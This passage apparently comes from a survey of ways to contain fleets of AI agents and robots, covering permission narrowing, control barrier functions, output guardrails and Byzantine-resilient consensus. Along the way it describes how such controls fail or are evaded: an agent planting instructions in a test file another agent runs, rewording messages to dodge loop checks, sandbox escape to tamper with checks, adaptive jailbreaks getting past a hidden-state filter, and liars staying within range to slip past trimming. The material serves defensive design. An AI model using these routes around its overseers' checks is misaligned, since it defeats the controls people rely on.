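The ground station also displayed the wind. The reading reached the drones' limit within about ten seconds of launch, but no alarm sounded and neither pilot knew the display was there. The operator now sends up individual drones to measure the wind before a show. One test drone can reveal a condition that would make all 500 fail, which a fence around each drone cannot do.

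### Boundaries for software agents

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, in which an agent can run code and see only the files placed there. A network allow-list names the addresses that programs in the sandbox may contact and blocks all others. Like a keep-in zone, it doesn't require anyone to think of every danger in advance, as a list of prohibited places would. Quotas limit how much money or time an agent may use. A short-lived credential is a key that stops working after a set period, so a stolen or forgotten key is useful only briefly.

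*Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that it is hard to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain the resources it can access. Permissions therefore usually cover particular files, accounts or devices. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives a sample record that lets a support worker read and summarise cases for one customer in one region until a stated time.

A single software action needs no braking distance, because the system can check a request before carrying it out. A spending limit does need a margin if the meter lags. If 20 agents each spend $3 a minute and the meter is 10 minutes behind, they can spend $600 that it has not yet shown, so a control that relies on the meter has to stop them when it reads $600 below the limit. This margin is like the allowance for a drone's reaction time, and it grows with the size of the fleet.

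### Permissions that narrow down the tree

Agents often start other agents, and a limit on the parent is of little use if the child can escape it. EdgeCitadel, the runtime underneath the Airlock containment system, therefore applies a simple rule. An administrator gives each agent a grant, which lists the types of action it may ever take and their targets. When a parent $p$ starts a child $c$, the child's scope for that task is at most the overlap between its own grant and its parent's scope:

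$$\text{Scope}(c)\subseteq \text{Grant}(c)\cap \text{Scope}(p)$$

Here is how the rule might work in a small programming team.

| Agent | Its own grant | Parent's scope | Most it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read code, edit code, run tests | None | Read code, edit code, run tests |
| Coder, started by the orchestrator | Read code, edit code, read customer records | Read code, edit code, run tests | Read code, edit code |
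| Tester, started by the coder | Read code, run tests, deploy | Read code, edit code | Read code |
| Tester, started by the orchestrator | Read code, run tests, deploy | Read code, edit code, run tests | Read code, run tests |

The coder cannot read customer records, although its grant includes them, because the orchestrator has no such permission to pass on. This remains true even if an attacker takes complete control of the coder. But the rule can get in the way of legitimate work. A tester started by the coder cannot run tests, so the orchestrator has to start it instead. A designer in a hurry might avoid this by giving the coder more permissions, and with too many such exceptions the rule would block very little.

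Time and money can follow the same rule. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a child's permission cannot outlast its parent's, and its budget cannot exceed what the parent has left. *L3M* (2026) describes another agent runtime, which treats the child's budget as a loan. It rejects any loan larger than the parent's remaining balance and returns the loan when the child retires. An orchestrator with $100 that has lent $40 to the coder can lend at most $60 to others. If agents can spend only what they have already received, a late bill cannot take the team over its limit.

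Limits on each agent separately are weaker, because the number of requests they allow multiplies with each level of delegation. *EdgeCitadel* (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026) describes an early version of the runtime that allowed a chain of at most five delegations, with a 90-second timeout and at most five requests outstanding at once. If every agent may have five requests outstanding, five levels of delegation still allow 3,905 requests in total. The later version therefore also sets deadlines and quotas for whole branches of the tree of delegations. The early version also checked for loops, in which one agent passes a task to another and gets it back, by comparing the first 200 characters of each message. An agent that reworded the start of its message would evade this check, and the loop would continue until it hit one of the other limits.

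In *L3M*, even a direct child of the top agent can exceed the permissions on that agent's list, because the child also gets access to its parent's own stored work, which the list does not mention. The runtime's designers had to include these additions in the bound on descendants' permissions. Not all systems narrow permissions by default. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) found in *When Child Inherits* that current frameworks can leave a child agent's access to resources unbounded.

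### Where the software boundary leaks

Safeguard's principle that the fence should work whatever the autopilot does also works well for software. Agents in EdgeCitadel hold no device credentials. They send each request to a separate program on the same host, which checks it and refuses anything out of scope. Device commands are checked again at execution. Zhan and colleagues audited this in 161 runs of a smart-home system with physical lamps, and each of the 1,870 recorded lamp changes matched a command that had passed through the checkpoint. Checking commands contains software more easily than drones, because a drone can drift across a boundary without issuing a command.

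The separation is weaker than Safeguard's, however, because the checking program shares a machine with the agents. An agent that broke out of its sandbox might be able to tamper with the checks, so designers concerned about that threat should run the checks on another machine. Configuration errors can also affect the whole fleet, as they did in Orlando. If 50 workers start from one template, a mistake in its allow-list leaves the same security hole in all 50.

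A more basic difficulty is that permissions follow the tree of parents and children, while information also moves sideways. In the programming team above, the coder is not allowed to run tests, but it can edit the files that the tester runs. If it puts a harmful instruction in a test file, the tester will execute it with the tester's permissions, and neither agent will have exceeded its scope. Shared services create the same kind of link, as the package repository did in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. A designer who wants a complete boundary has to find all such links and decide which ones the work needs.

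Limiting agents becomes harder when they belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can control the whole system only while it governs every agent in it. In a shared marketplace, it has to rely on rules that others have agreed to, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which each child agent carries a credential signed with its parent's key. The child's credential can't grant more permissions than the parent has or expire later than the parent's. Another organisation's system can follow the signatures back to a trusted root and check what a visiting agent may do, but the credential protects only the services that check it.

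An agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. In the smart-home experiment described earlier, the assistant that sent 13 faulty lamp commands had permission to operate the lamp. The agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's build file was supposed to free up space in that store, so it needed permission to delete files. Permission to delete only its own team's files would have prevented the loss, but somebody would have had to foresee the problem when setting up the task.

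## Checking each action with a control barrier function

Permissions allow or forbid an action in general, but the same action can be safe at one moment and harmful the next. For example, a robot can safely drive forward at 1 m/s in an empty aisle, but not when another robot is half a metre ahead. A safety filter checks each proposed action against the current situation and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Roboticists often build such filters around a control barrier function, because it comes with a proof that the system will stay safe if certain conditions hold. Several groups have recently tried to build similar filters for language models, where those conditions are much harder to meet.

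### How the method works

The method starts from the state, a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a group of robots, it might contain every robot's position and speed. The dynamics are equations that predict how the state $x$ will change under a command $u$. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, write them as

$$\dot{x}=f(x)+g(x)\,u,$$

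where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, $f$ describes what happens without any command, and $g$ describes what the command adds.

The designer then chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. The states with $h(x)\ge 0$ make up the safe set. If two robots must stay at least a metre apart, $h$ can be the gap between them minus one metre.

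It isn't enough to check that $h$ is positive now, because the robots may already be moving too fast to stop. The filter therefore limits how quickly $h$ may fall:

$$\dot{h}(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\alpha$ is a function that is zero when $h$ is zero and grows as $h$ grows. The simplest choice is a constant times $h$, and engineers usually write $\alpha$ for the constant too. With this rule, $h$ may fall quickly when the robots are far apart, slowly when they are close, and not at all when $h$ is zero. Since $h$ changes continuously, it can't become negative without passing through zero, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

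To apply the rule, the filter takes the command $u_{\text{des}}$ that the robot's ordinary controller proposes and solves

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot{h}(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

The filter solves a quadratic program, which a computer can do quickly enough to repeat for every command. If the proposed command already satisfies the rule, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the rule.

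The proof's one demanding condition is that, in every safe state, the robots must have some command within their physical limits that satisfies the rule. Otherwise, $h$ is not a control barrier function.

### Two robots on a line

Suppose two robots face each other on a line and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Their commands set their speeds directly, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. Since $h$ is the gap minus 1 metre, it falls at the robots' combined closing speed, which may therefore be at most 0.5 times $h$. At a gap of 5 metres, $h$ is 4, so they may close at up to 2 m/s. Starting from that gap, if they always approach as fast as the rule permits, they are about 1.03 metres apart after 10 seconds.

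Now suppose a fault makes one robot drive forward at 1.5 m/s whatever happens. The healthy robot has to make up the difference.

| Gap (m) | $h$ (m) | Highest total closing speed (m/s) | What the healthy robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2.5 | Advance at up to 1.0 m/s |
| 5 | 4 | 2.0 | Advance at up to 0.5 m/s |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | Stand still |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | Retreat at 0.5 m/s or faster |
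| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Retreat at 1.0 m/s or faster |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Retreat at 1.5 m/s or faster |

If the healthy robot's controller outputs a forward speed of 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until the gap narrows to 6 metres. It then slows the robot, stops it at 4 metres and reverses it if the gap narrows further.

The guarantee fails if the healthy robot cannot retreat at 1.5 m/s. If its top speed in reverse is 1 m/s, it has no command that satisfies the rule once the gap is below 2 metres. The gap then shrinks by half a metre every second and reaches 1 metre after two seconds. A wall behind the healthy robot would also leave it without a safe command. In either case, the robots can collide even if the filter's calculations are correct.

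The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how hard the healthy robot must accelerate. With $\alpha$ at 2 per second, the robot could stay still until the gap was 1.75 metres, which leaves more room for useful work. But it would then have to accelerate backwards at 3 m/s², compared with 0.75 m/s² in the original example.

Commands to many robots set acceleration rather than speed. Such a command doesn't immediately change the closing speed, so the filter can't use it to satisfy the rule above. Garg and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a higher-order barrier function. The designer defines a second function, $\psi=\dot{h}+\alpha h$, and keeps it from becoming negative in the same way. If the two robots close at 2 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, $\psi$ is exactly zero, and their combined braking must be at least 1 m/s².

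Garg and colleagues note that nobody has a simple way to find a valid barrier function for an arbitrary system, and that limits on the commands make the search harder. They also note that the filter finds the best command only for the current moment. For example, two robots that meet in a narrow corridor might both stop and never move again, which avoids a collision but keeps them from reaching their destinations.

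### Robots that do not cooperate

Most barrier methods for groups of robots assume that every robot applies the filter. *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2021) addresses the case where some robots try to cause a collision. For each adversarial robot, the method calculates the most harmful command that its motors allow, and the healthy robots choose commands that satisfy the rule even then. This also covers any milder misbehaviour, such as a stuck wheel. The example above works this way if 1.5 m/s is the faulty robot's top speed.

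A robot's computer measures the state only at intervals and keeps the same command between measurements. If the gap between two robots shrinks at 2 m/s and they update their commands ten times a second, they get 20 centimetres closer between updates. Usevitch and Panagou add a margin to the rule to cover this, along with small disturbances and differences between the robots' clocks.

In their first simulation, five wheeled robots moved in formation past obstacles while two of them chased the nearest healthy robot. The healthy robots stayed safe, but they broke the safety limit when the researchers reran the simulation without the extra margin. In a second simulation, four healthy and four adversarial robots flew among ten obstacles, and the healthy ones again stayed safe.

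The adversaries' top speed was half that of the healthy robots in the first simulation and three-quarters in the second, so a healthy robot could outrun its pursuer. The theory doesn't guarantee that a safe command will always exist. Usevitch and Panagou show that safety can't be guaranteed when adversaries surround a healthy robot or pin it against an obstacle. When the quadratic program had no solution in the simulations, the robots used the most protective command they had.

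This method also requires the healthy robots to know which others are adversarial. They could treat every neighbour as an adversary, but then healthy robots could not work close together. If both robots on the line were healthy and each allowed for the other moving at 1.5 m/s, they would stop 4 metres apart and back away if they got any closer, so they could not do a job that needed them 2 metres apart.

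Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, try to avoid this drawback without knowing which robots are faulty. Each robot has a separate $\alpha$ for each neighbour and adjusts it according to a trust score. The score depends on the margin by which the neighbour's movement satisfies the rule, and on whether the neighbour turns aside from its direct route to keep the gap open. A higher score raises $\alpha$, which allows the two robots to come closer together.

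Changing $\alpha$ doesn't by itself break the proof, because $\alpha h$ is zero at the edge of the safe set for any $\alpha$. But the proof assumes unlimited control, and a robot that could accelerate without limit could trust the wrong neighbour and still back away in time. Parwana and colleagues leave realistic limits to future work. With real motors, misplaced trust could be dangerous, because a larger $\alpha$ lets a hostile neighbour come closer before the robot reacts.

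In their simulation, three healthy robots had to reach their targets while two others crossed their paths without regard for anyone and a third chased one of the healthy robots. The healthy robots strayed from their paths and failed to reach their targets when $\alpha$ was fixed at 0.8, but arrived on time when the trust score adjusted $\alpha$. The chaser still started with a positive score, because the initial $\alpha$ was so conservative that even the chaser's movements easily satisfied the rule. The method also needs perfect measurements of every robot's state and a prediction of each neighbour's movement with a known maximum error.

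*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to settings with pedestrians and human-driven cars, which a designer can identify but not program. The controllable robots have to compensate for them, but each robot sees only part of the scene, so it estimates the states it cannot see by exchanging estimates with its neighbours. It then calculates $h$ from these estimates and subtracts a correction, chosen so that satisfying its own version of the rule is enough to satisfy the true one. The robots must also know the true current value of $h$, which in collision avoidance could come from a distance sensor.

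*Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) extends the worst-case method by replacing the single number $h$ with a matrix. The system is safe when the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This form can express requirements such as "at least three of these five conditions must hold". Related barrier functions can keep a communication network robust while the robots move, which matters for the methods in the next section.

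| Work | What healthy robots must know about the others | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Usevitch and Panagou | Which are adversarial, and their physical limits | Two simulations |
| Parwana and colleagues | Exact states, and movements to within a known error | One simulation |
| Peng and colleagues | Which are uncontrollable; at least one robot must observe each | One simulation |
| Usevitch | Which are adversarial, and their physical limits | None, proofs only |

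None of the four includes a test on physical robots. Three of them also assume a correct list of the faulty or uncontrollable agents, so their guarantees can be no more reliable than the method that produces it. If a faulty robot is missing from the list, the other robots make no allowance for it.

### A language model above the filter

The easiest way to combine a language model with a barrier function is to let the model direct a robot while the barrier function filters its commands. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems of this kind. The model changes goals and settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller moves the machine and reacts within milliseconds. A late answer from the model then resembles a delay in a control network, and a failed request resembles a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous settings.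 Du and Chan treat a false answer as a disturbance, whose effect engineers can limit if they know how large the error can be.

They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. Collision avoidance may be an easier case than stability, because a filter that can override any command needs no bound on the language model's error. But in Du and Chan's framework the model may also adjust constraints and controller settings. A model that can change the minimum gap from 1 metre to 10 centimetres can defeat the filter without breaking its rule, so the designer should not let the model change $h$ or $\alpha$.

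### Training a guardrail on consequences

A language model that acts on web pages or files usually has no conventional controller underneath. Most guardrails for such agents classify each output as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. *From Refusal to Recovery* argues that blocking often doesn't prevent harm, since a driving agent that refuses to steer near an obstacle will still hit it. It proposes ReGuard, in which a monitor checks each proposed action and a fallback policy replaces the unsafe ones.

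ReGuard's designers first define a margin $\ell$ in the outside world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They then use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small language model to estimate

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

where $z$ represents what the agent has read and done so far, $\pi$ is any way of choosing actions from now on, and $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. In words, $V$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to avoid failure. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable, so $V$ marks out the safe set much as $h$ does. The difference is that an engineer can inspect a formula for $h$, while here $V$ is the estimate of a trained network.

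In the driving test, a model steered a simulated car past obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions about a written description of the scene.

| What chose the steering | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|
| A guardrail that knew the true positions | 85.2% |
| ReGuard, which had only the text | 77.3% |
| A model trained on another model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% |
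| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% |

The last two models are old, so the table is weak evidence of what current models could do untrained. A model that also learned from judgements of single actions, but got them from the guardrail that had access to the true positions, reached 81.9%. Accurate information about consequences seems to have mattered more than the exact training method.

The researchers also tested ReGuard with three Llama models of different sizes and compared it with a flag-and-block guardrail. They built this guardrail by training a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next step would cause a failure. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the run whenever it predicted a failure, and no more runs reached the goal than without a guardrail. Adding a fallback policy to LlamaGuard did not help much, because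 by the time the next step was dangerous, it was often too late to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

ReGuard's monitor was far from guaranteeing safety. It recognised 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but only 56% of those from which the policy could not. It let through the other 44%, which led to failures the policy couldn't prevent. A hundred agents using the same monitor would all share this weakness.

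In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart below a budget of $50 before checkout, and it could remove at most five items. The margin was the budget minus the cart's total. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the small Llama model it was built on. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. Eight carts are too few to conclude much from the difference, and ordinary code could do this job, since removing the five most expensive items lowers the total as much as possible.

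The third test comes closest to a fleet, because one model had to influence another. ReGuard gave written advice to a second language model that played a human driver. The driver reached the goal in 44.9% of runs without advice and 64.2% with it. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, advice raised the success rate from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of runs still failed. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so much of the shortfall presumably came from the driver not following the advice, which can't happen when a filter replaces the steering command directly.

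In all three tests, the guardrail protected a single agent or driver and needed a simulator that could show the consequences of an action. Simulating driving or shopping is fairly easy, but simulating a company with fifty working agents would be a much larger project, and errors in the simulator would lead to errors in the guardrail.

### Barriers inside the model

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions to the text a model produces. It uses the model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each token, or fragment of text. The researchers trained small networks, which serve as $h$, to give positive values for hidden states from safe answers and negative values for those from harmful answers. At each token, the filter checks the hidden state and, if necessary, shifts it by the smallest amount that satisfies the barrier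 rule. Since nobody has equations for how a hidden state evolves, the filter uses the change since the previous token as a rough local model.

Tran and colleagues tested this on four models, using nine standard methods of provoking harmful answers and an adaptive attack that searches for prompts that get past the defense.

| Model | Standard attacks that succeeded, without and with the filter | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, without and with the filter |
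|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |

The filter worked well against standard attacks, but attackers who adapted to it still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. On Qwen, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, up from 29%. A larger $\alpha$ loosens the rule inside the safe set but requires a faster return from outside it. Even at the lower setting, Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 25% to 13%, although the other three models lost little or nothing.

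Tran and colleagues trained 14 separate barriers, one for each category of risk, and combined them afterwards without retraining. This would be useful in a fleet, where different agents need different limits. The share of Qwen's answers that were harmful fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its models through an ordinary API cannot use it.

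An earlier barrier filter for text could let the output come arbitrarily close to a toxicity threshold. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the text approaches a chosen distance from the threshold. That distance leaves some room for small errors before the text crosses the threshold.

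Their test used a toy model that processes two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 trials, neither filter let the toxicity score cross the threshold. The score's median closest distance to the threshold was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the old one, out of a possible 0.5. But the new filter needed about 56 times as much intervention, and in 1.3% of trials the score entered the safety margin, which should be impossible according to the proof. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the program made corrections in steps, while the proof assumes they are continuous. The proof also assumes that a correction can be as large as necessary. They make no claims about deployed language models.

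These proofs concern the score that a classifier gives to a hidden state or a piece of text. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended safety property. A further problem for containment is that harmful messages between agents often look harmless. In the invented factory case, the message "Expected demand is 105K units" was not toxic, but it was enough to fill a warehouse with unwanted material.

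### Where the proof survives in software

The filter's design is fairly easy to adapt to software agents, because a checkpoint that refuses forbidden tool calls could also replace them with safer ones. The safety proof is harder to adapt because it relies on a robot's measurable state, known dynamics and limited speed, and software would need equivalents of these.

A spending cap for a whole fleet meets these requirements. Let $h$ be the cap minus all the money that the agents have committed so far. Purchases happen in steps, so the rule becomes

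$$h_{k+1}\ge(1-\alpha)\,h_k,$$

where $k$ counts the periods and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the cap is $10,000, the agents have committed $9,000, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 per hour. They may then commit at most $200 in the next hour and $160 in the hour after that. After five hours at the highest permitted rate, $328 is still left, which gives somebody time to notice that the agents are spending too much. With $\alpha$ at 1, the rule is just an ordinary budget check.

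This guarantee is arguably stronger than the one for robots, because it rests on arithmetic instead of a model of motors and wheels. But the filter has to track spending across the whole fleet. If it checks two simultaneous $800 orders against the same remaining $1,000, it approves both and the fleet ends up $600 over its cap. The filter must therefore process requests one at a time and reserve the money before it approves an order. If the final price is uncertain, it should reserve the highest possible price.

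An agent that can pay without going through the filter is like the faulty robot on the line. Suppose it has a company card with a limit of $300 an hour, in an hour when the whole fleet may commit only $200. If it spends the full $300, the healthy agents would have to stop spending and also recover $100, for example by cancelling orders. Unlike a robot, which can usually back away, they may be unable to undo a purchase. It is safer to route every payment through the filter, or to subtract everything the card could spend from the cap in advance.

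Refusing an action is a good fallback for purchases, because a fleet that buys nothing stays under its cap. Refusal is not always safe for other actions. If an agent is halfway through moving a database, refusing its next command could leave the data split between two systems. The designer would need a fallback that finishes or reverses the move, and would have to check before each step that this was still possible.

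The proof doesn't work for misleading advice. Suppose a research agent tells a purchasing agent that an unreliable supplier is reliable. The harm depends on how the purchasing agent responds, which nobody can measure or calculate in advance, and one sentence can change a decision of any size. A designer could train a classifier to score the advice and use the score as $h$, but the proof would then cover only the score, not the purchasing agent's response.

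There is also no dependable way to undo the effect of a false message, because an agent may acknowledge a later correction and carry on regardless, as some did in the failed runs described earlier. A designer can still put a barrier at the point where an agent turns advice into an action with measurable effects. A limit on the value of a single order, if set low enough, would stop the purchase of 105,000 units, but it would not stop an order of ordinary size from the unreliable supplier.

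## Limiting how much one agent can influence the others

A filter on actions does little about an agent that misleads other agents, like the research agent that vouched for an unreliable supplier. For robots that exchange only numbers, roboticists have a good solution called resilient consensus, which lets the healthy robots agree on a number even though some of the values they receive are false. Robots in a fleet often have to agree in this way on a heading, a meeting point or the level of pollution in a lake.

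### Why one liar can steer an average

To agree on a value, each robot ordinarily keeps replacing its own value with the average of that value and its neighbours' values. A robot's neighbours are the robots it can receive messages from.

Suppose five robots can all hear each other. Four are healthy and hold the values 9, 10, 10 and 11, and the fifth is stuck at 100. After one round of averaging, the four healthy robots are all at 28. After two rounds they are at 42.4, and after ten they are at about 90. The healthy robots keep moving towards the faulty one, which never moves towards them, so it can mislead them without a clever strategy.

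LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, fix this with a small change to the rule, which they call W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The designer first chooses $F$, the largest number of bad neighbours that any healthy robot must withstand. In each round, every healthy robot then does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
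2. It drops the $F$ largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with whatever is left.

For example, suppose $F$ is 1 and a healthy robot at 10 has neighbours at 9, 10, 11 and 100. The robot drops the highest value, 100, and the lowest, 9. It then averages its own 10 with the remaining 10 and 11, and moves to 10.33. Plain averaging would have moved it to 28.

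The robot has discarded an honest 9 because it doesn't know which neighbour is faulty and doesn't try to find out. In return, the trimming guarantees that the healthy robots' values never leave the range they started in. If a false value above the robot's own survives the trimming, the robot must have dropped $F$ other values at least as high. At most $F$ neighbours are faulty, including the one whose value survived, so at least one of the dropped values is honest. The false value therefore lies between the robot's own value and that honest one. The same argument applies to false values below the robot's own.

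Within that range, a liar may still have a lot of influence. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents, with the best-connected one as the liar. Under plain averaging, it pulled the others outside their starting range and kept them from agreeing. Under W-MSR, the others did agree, but the liar could still have brought them to any value between 0 and 1, their starting range, by holding to that value. This hardly matters for healthy thermometers that differ by half a degree, but it matters much more as healthy agents' starting estimates get further apart.

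### How well connected the fleet must be

Keeping values in range doesn't ensure that the robots ever agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four robots, where each robot is linked to all the others in its own group and to two in the other group. The robots within each group start at the same value, but the two groups start at different values, and $F$ is 2. Each robot drops the two values it receives from the other group as extreme, so no robot ever changes its value, even though none is faulty.

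The example network has many links, but no robot has enough links to the other group. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a property called *r*-robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. The example isn't 3-robust, because every robot has only two neighbours outside its group.

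If each healthy agent has at most $F$ bad neighbours, a $(2F+1)$-robust network guarantees that the healthy agents converge on a common value, even if the bad agents are Byzantine and tell different neighbours different things. For example, the network must be 3-robust to withstand one bad neighbour per healthy agent and 5-robust to withstand two. This requirement can't be relaxed in general, since some $2F$-robust networks fail. The fleet as a whole may contain more than $F$ bad agents, because the limit applies only to each healthy agent's neighbours.

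In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used a computer to check a related theorem for a fixed network with at most $F$ lying agents in total, each sending the same values to everyone. They had to supply a missing proof that values stay in range and correct an imprecise statement of the theorem, but the result held.

Checking whether a network is robust is laborious because the definition covers every pair of groups, which means about 2.4 million pairs for 14 agents and about 100 trillion for 30. Building a robust network is much easier. Five agents all linked to each other form a 3-robust network, and it stays 3-robust if each new agent links to at least three existing ones. A fleet of 100 built this way needs 295 links, compared with 4,950 if every agent were linked to every other.

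### Keeping the network robust while robots move

Robots that communicate over short distances gain and lose links as they move, so a robust network may stop being robust when the fleet passes through a narrow corridor. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) treats robustness as a safety requirement on the robots' movements, for a fleet in which a few leaders send out a value that the followers should adopt.

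Lee and Panagou's version of robustness can be tested quickly. The leaders start as active, and any follower with at least $r$ active neighbours becomes active too. This repeats, and the network is robust enough if every follower ends up active. Lee and Panagou turn this test into a smooth function of the robots' positions and use it as a control barrier function. The robots can then change formation freely, and the filter adjusts their commands only when the network is about to become less robust than required. They tested the method in simulations and on real robots.

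The calculation uses the positions of the whole fleet, which is awkward if some robots lie about theirs. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, therefore look for a condition that each robot can maintain using only local information. They prove that W-MSR works if every healthy robot always has at least

$$F+\left\lfloor\frac{n}{2}\right\rfloor$$

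neighbours, where $n$ is the size of the fleet and the brackets mean rounding down. With ten robots and one liar, each healthy robot needs six neighbours. With 100 robots and one liar, it needs 51.

This is easy to check but hard for a large fleet to maintain, because each robot has to stay within radio range of more than half the others. A fleet that has to search a large area can't do that. Lee and Panagou also assume that the bad robots send false messages but otherwise move normally. If a robot might also ram its neighbours, staying close enough to communicate reliably puts the others at risk of collision.

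### Making lies expensive

W-MSR keeps no record of robots' past behavior, so it treats a robot that has repeatedly sent nonsense the same as one that has always been right. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tried a system in which robots lose influence when they send bad data.

In one experiment, 24 small wheeled robots moved around a floor of black and white tiles, about 1.9 metres square, and estimated what share of the tiles was white. The right answer was 25%. Each robot measured the floor beneath it and paid tokens to submit its estimate. A program running on a blockchain, a shared record of which every robot kept a copy, compared the estimates and rejected outliers. Robots whose estimates it accepted earned tokens, and the others lost what they had paid. Every robot also received a basic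 income, but the payments became less and less frequent, so a robot that kept submitting bad estimates soon couldn't afford to submit more.

The experimenters made up to nine of the robots Byzantine by having them always report 0%, and the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of fifteen correct reports and nine zeros would be 15.6%, which is wrong by more than 9 points. The swarm took longer to settle on an answer when more robots were Byzantine, because fewer of the estimates were usable.

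The experiment is encouraging because it used real robots and more than a third of the swarm was bad, although there were only five runs per setting. But the bad robots sent very simple false reports, and Strobel and colleagues say that smarter ones could circumvent their program. A robot might, for instance, earn tokens with honest reports and spend them on false ones later. The system can also penalize healthy robots. In one simulated run, two healthy robots sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far less than the other healthy robots for the rest of the run.

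### Language models that have to agree on a number

The closest software equivalent is a group of language-model agents that must agree on a number. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents to agree on an integer between 0 and 50, and added Byzantine agents that tried to prevent agreement. All the agents ran on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and each could receive messages from every other agent. Under classical theory, agreement is possible in such a network if there are at least 3f + 1 agents in total, where f is the number of Byzantine agents, so 15 honest agents should be able to withstand seven Byzantine ones.

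The honest agents often failed to agree when there were two liars. At one setting of the models' randomness, they agreed in 7 of 10 trials without liars, 1 of 10 with two liars and 3 of 10 with four. These results don't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that some rule for updating the values will work, not that a language model will follow such a rule when asked to cooperate.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter, in ordinary code, that removed the highest and lowest values before each honest agent read the rest. Agreement rose to 10 of 10 trials with either number of liars. When they set the filter to expect six liars but included none, agreement still rose from 6 of 10 trials to 10 of 10. A designer who knows only the maximum number of bad agents can apparently set the filter to that number without much harm.

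The filter would probably do worse against a more skilled adversary than it did in this test. The Byzantine agents were instructed to push towards extreme values, which the filter removes, and were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that Byzantine agents could evade it by staying within the honest agents' range. On a network with fewer links, the agents already agreed most of the time and the filter added little.

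The proof doesn't quite carry over to language models either. In W-MSR, a robot averages the surviving values, so the result stays within their range. A language model that reads those values can still propose one outside that range. If ordinary code also calculates the average, the guarantee holds in full. For forecasts, prices and other numbers, it seems clearly better to have language models produce the initial estimates and code combine them.

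Warning agents that others in the group may be lying can make it harder for them to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, groups without any Byzantine agents reached agreement more readily when their prompts didn't mention that such agents might be present.

### Who reports to whom

Most messages between software agents aren't numbers, so researchers have also studied whether the way a team is organized can limit the damage from a faulty member. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent faulty in each of six systems and tested the systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging other models' answers. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

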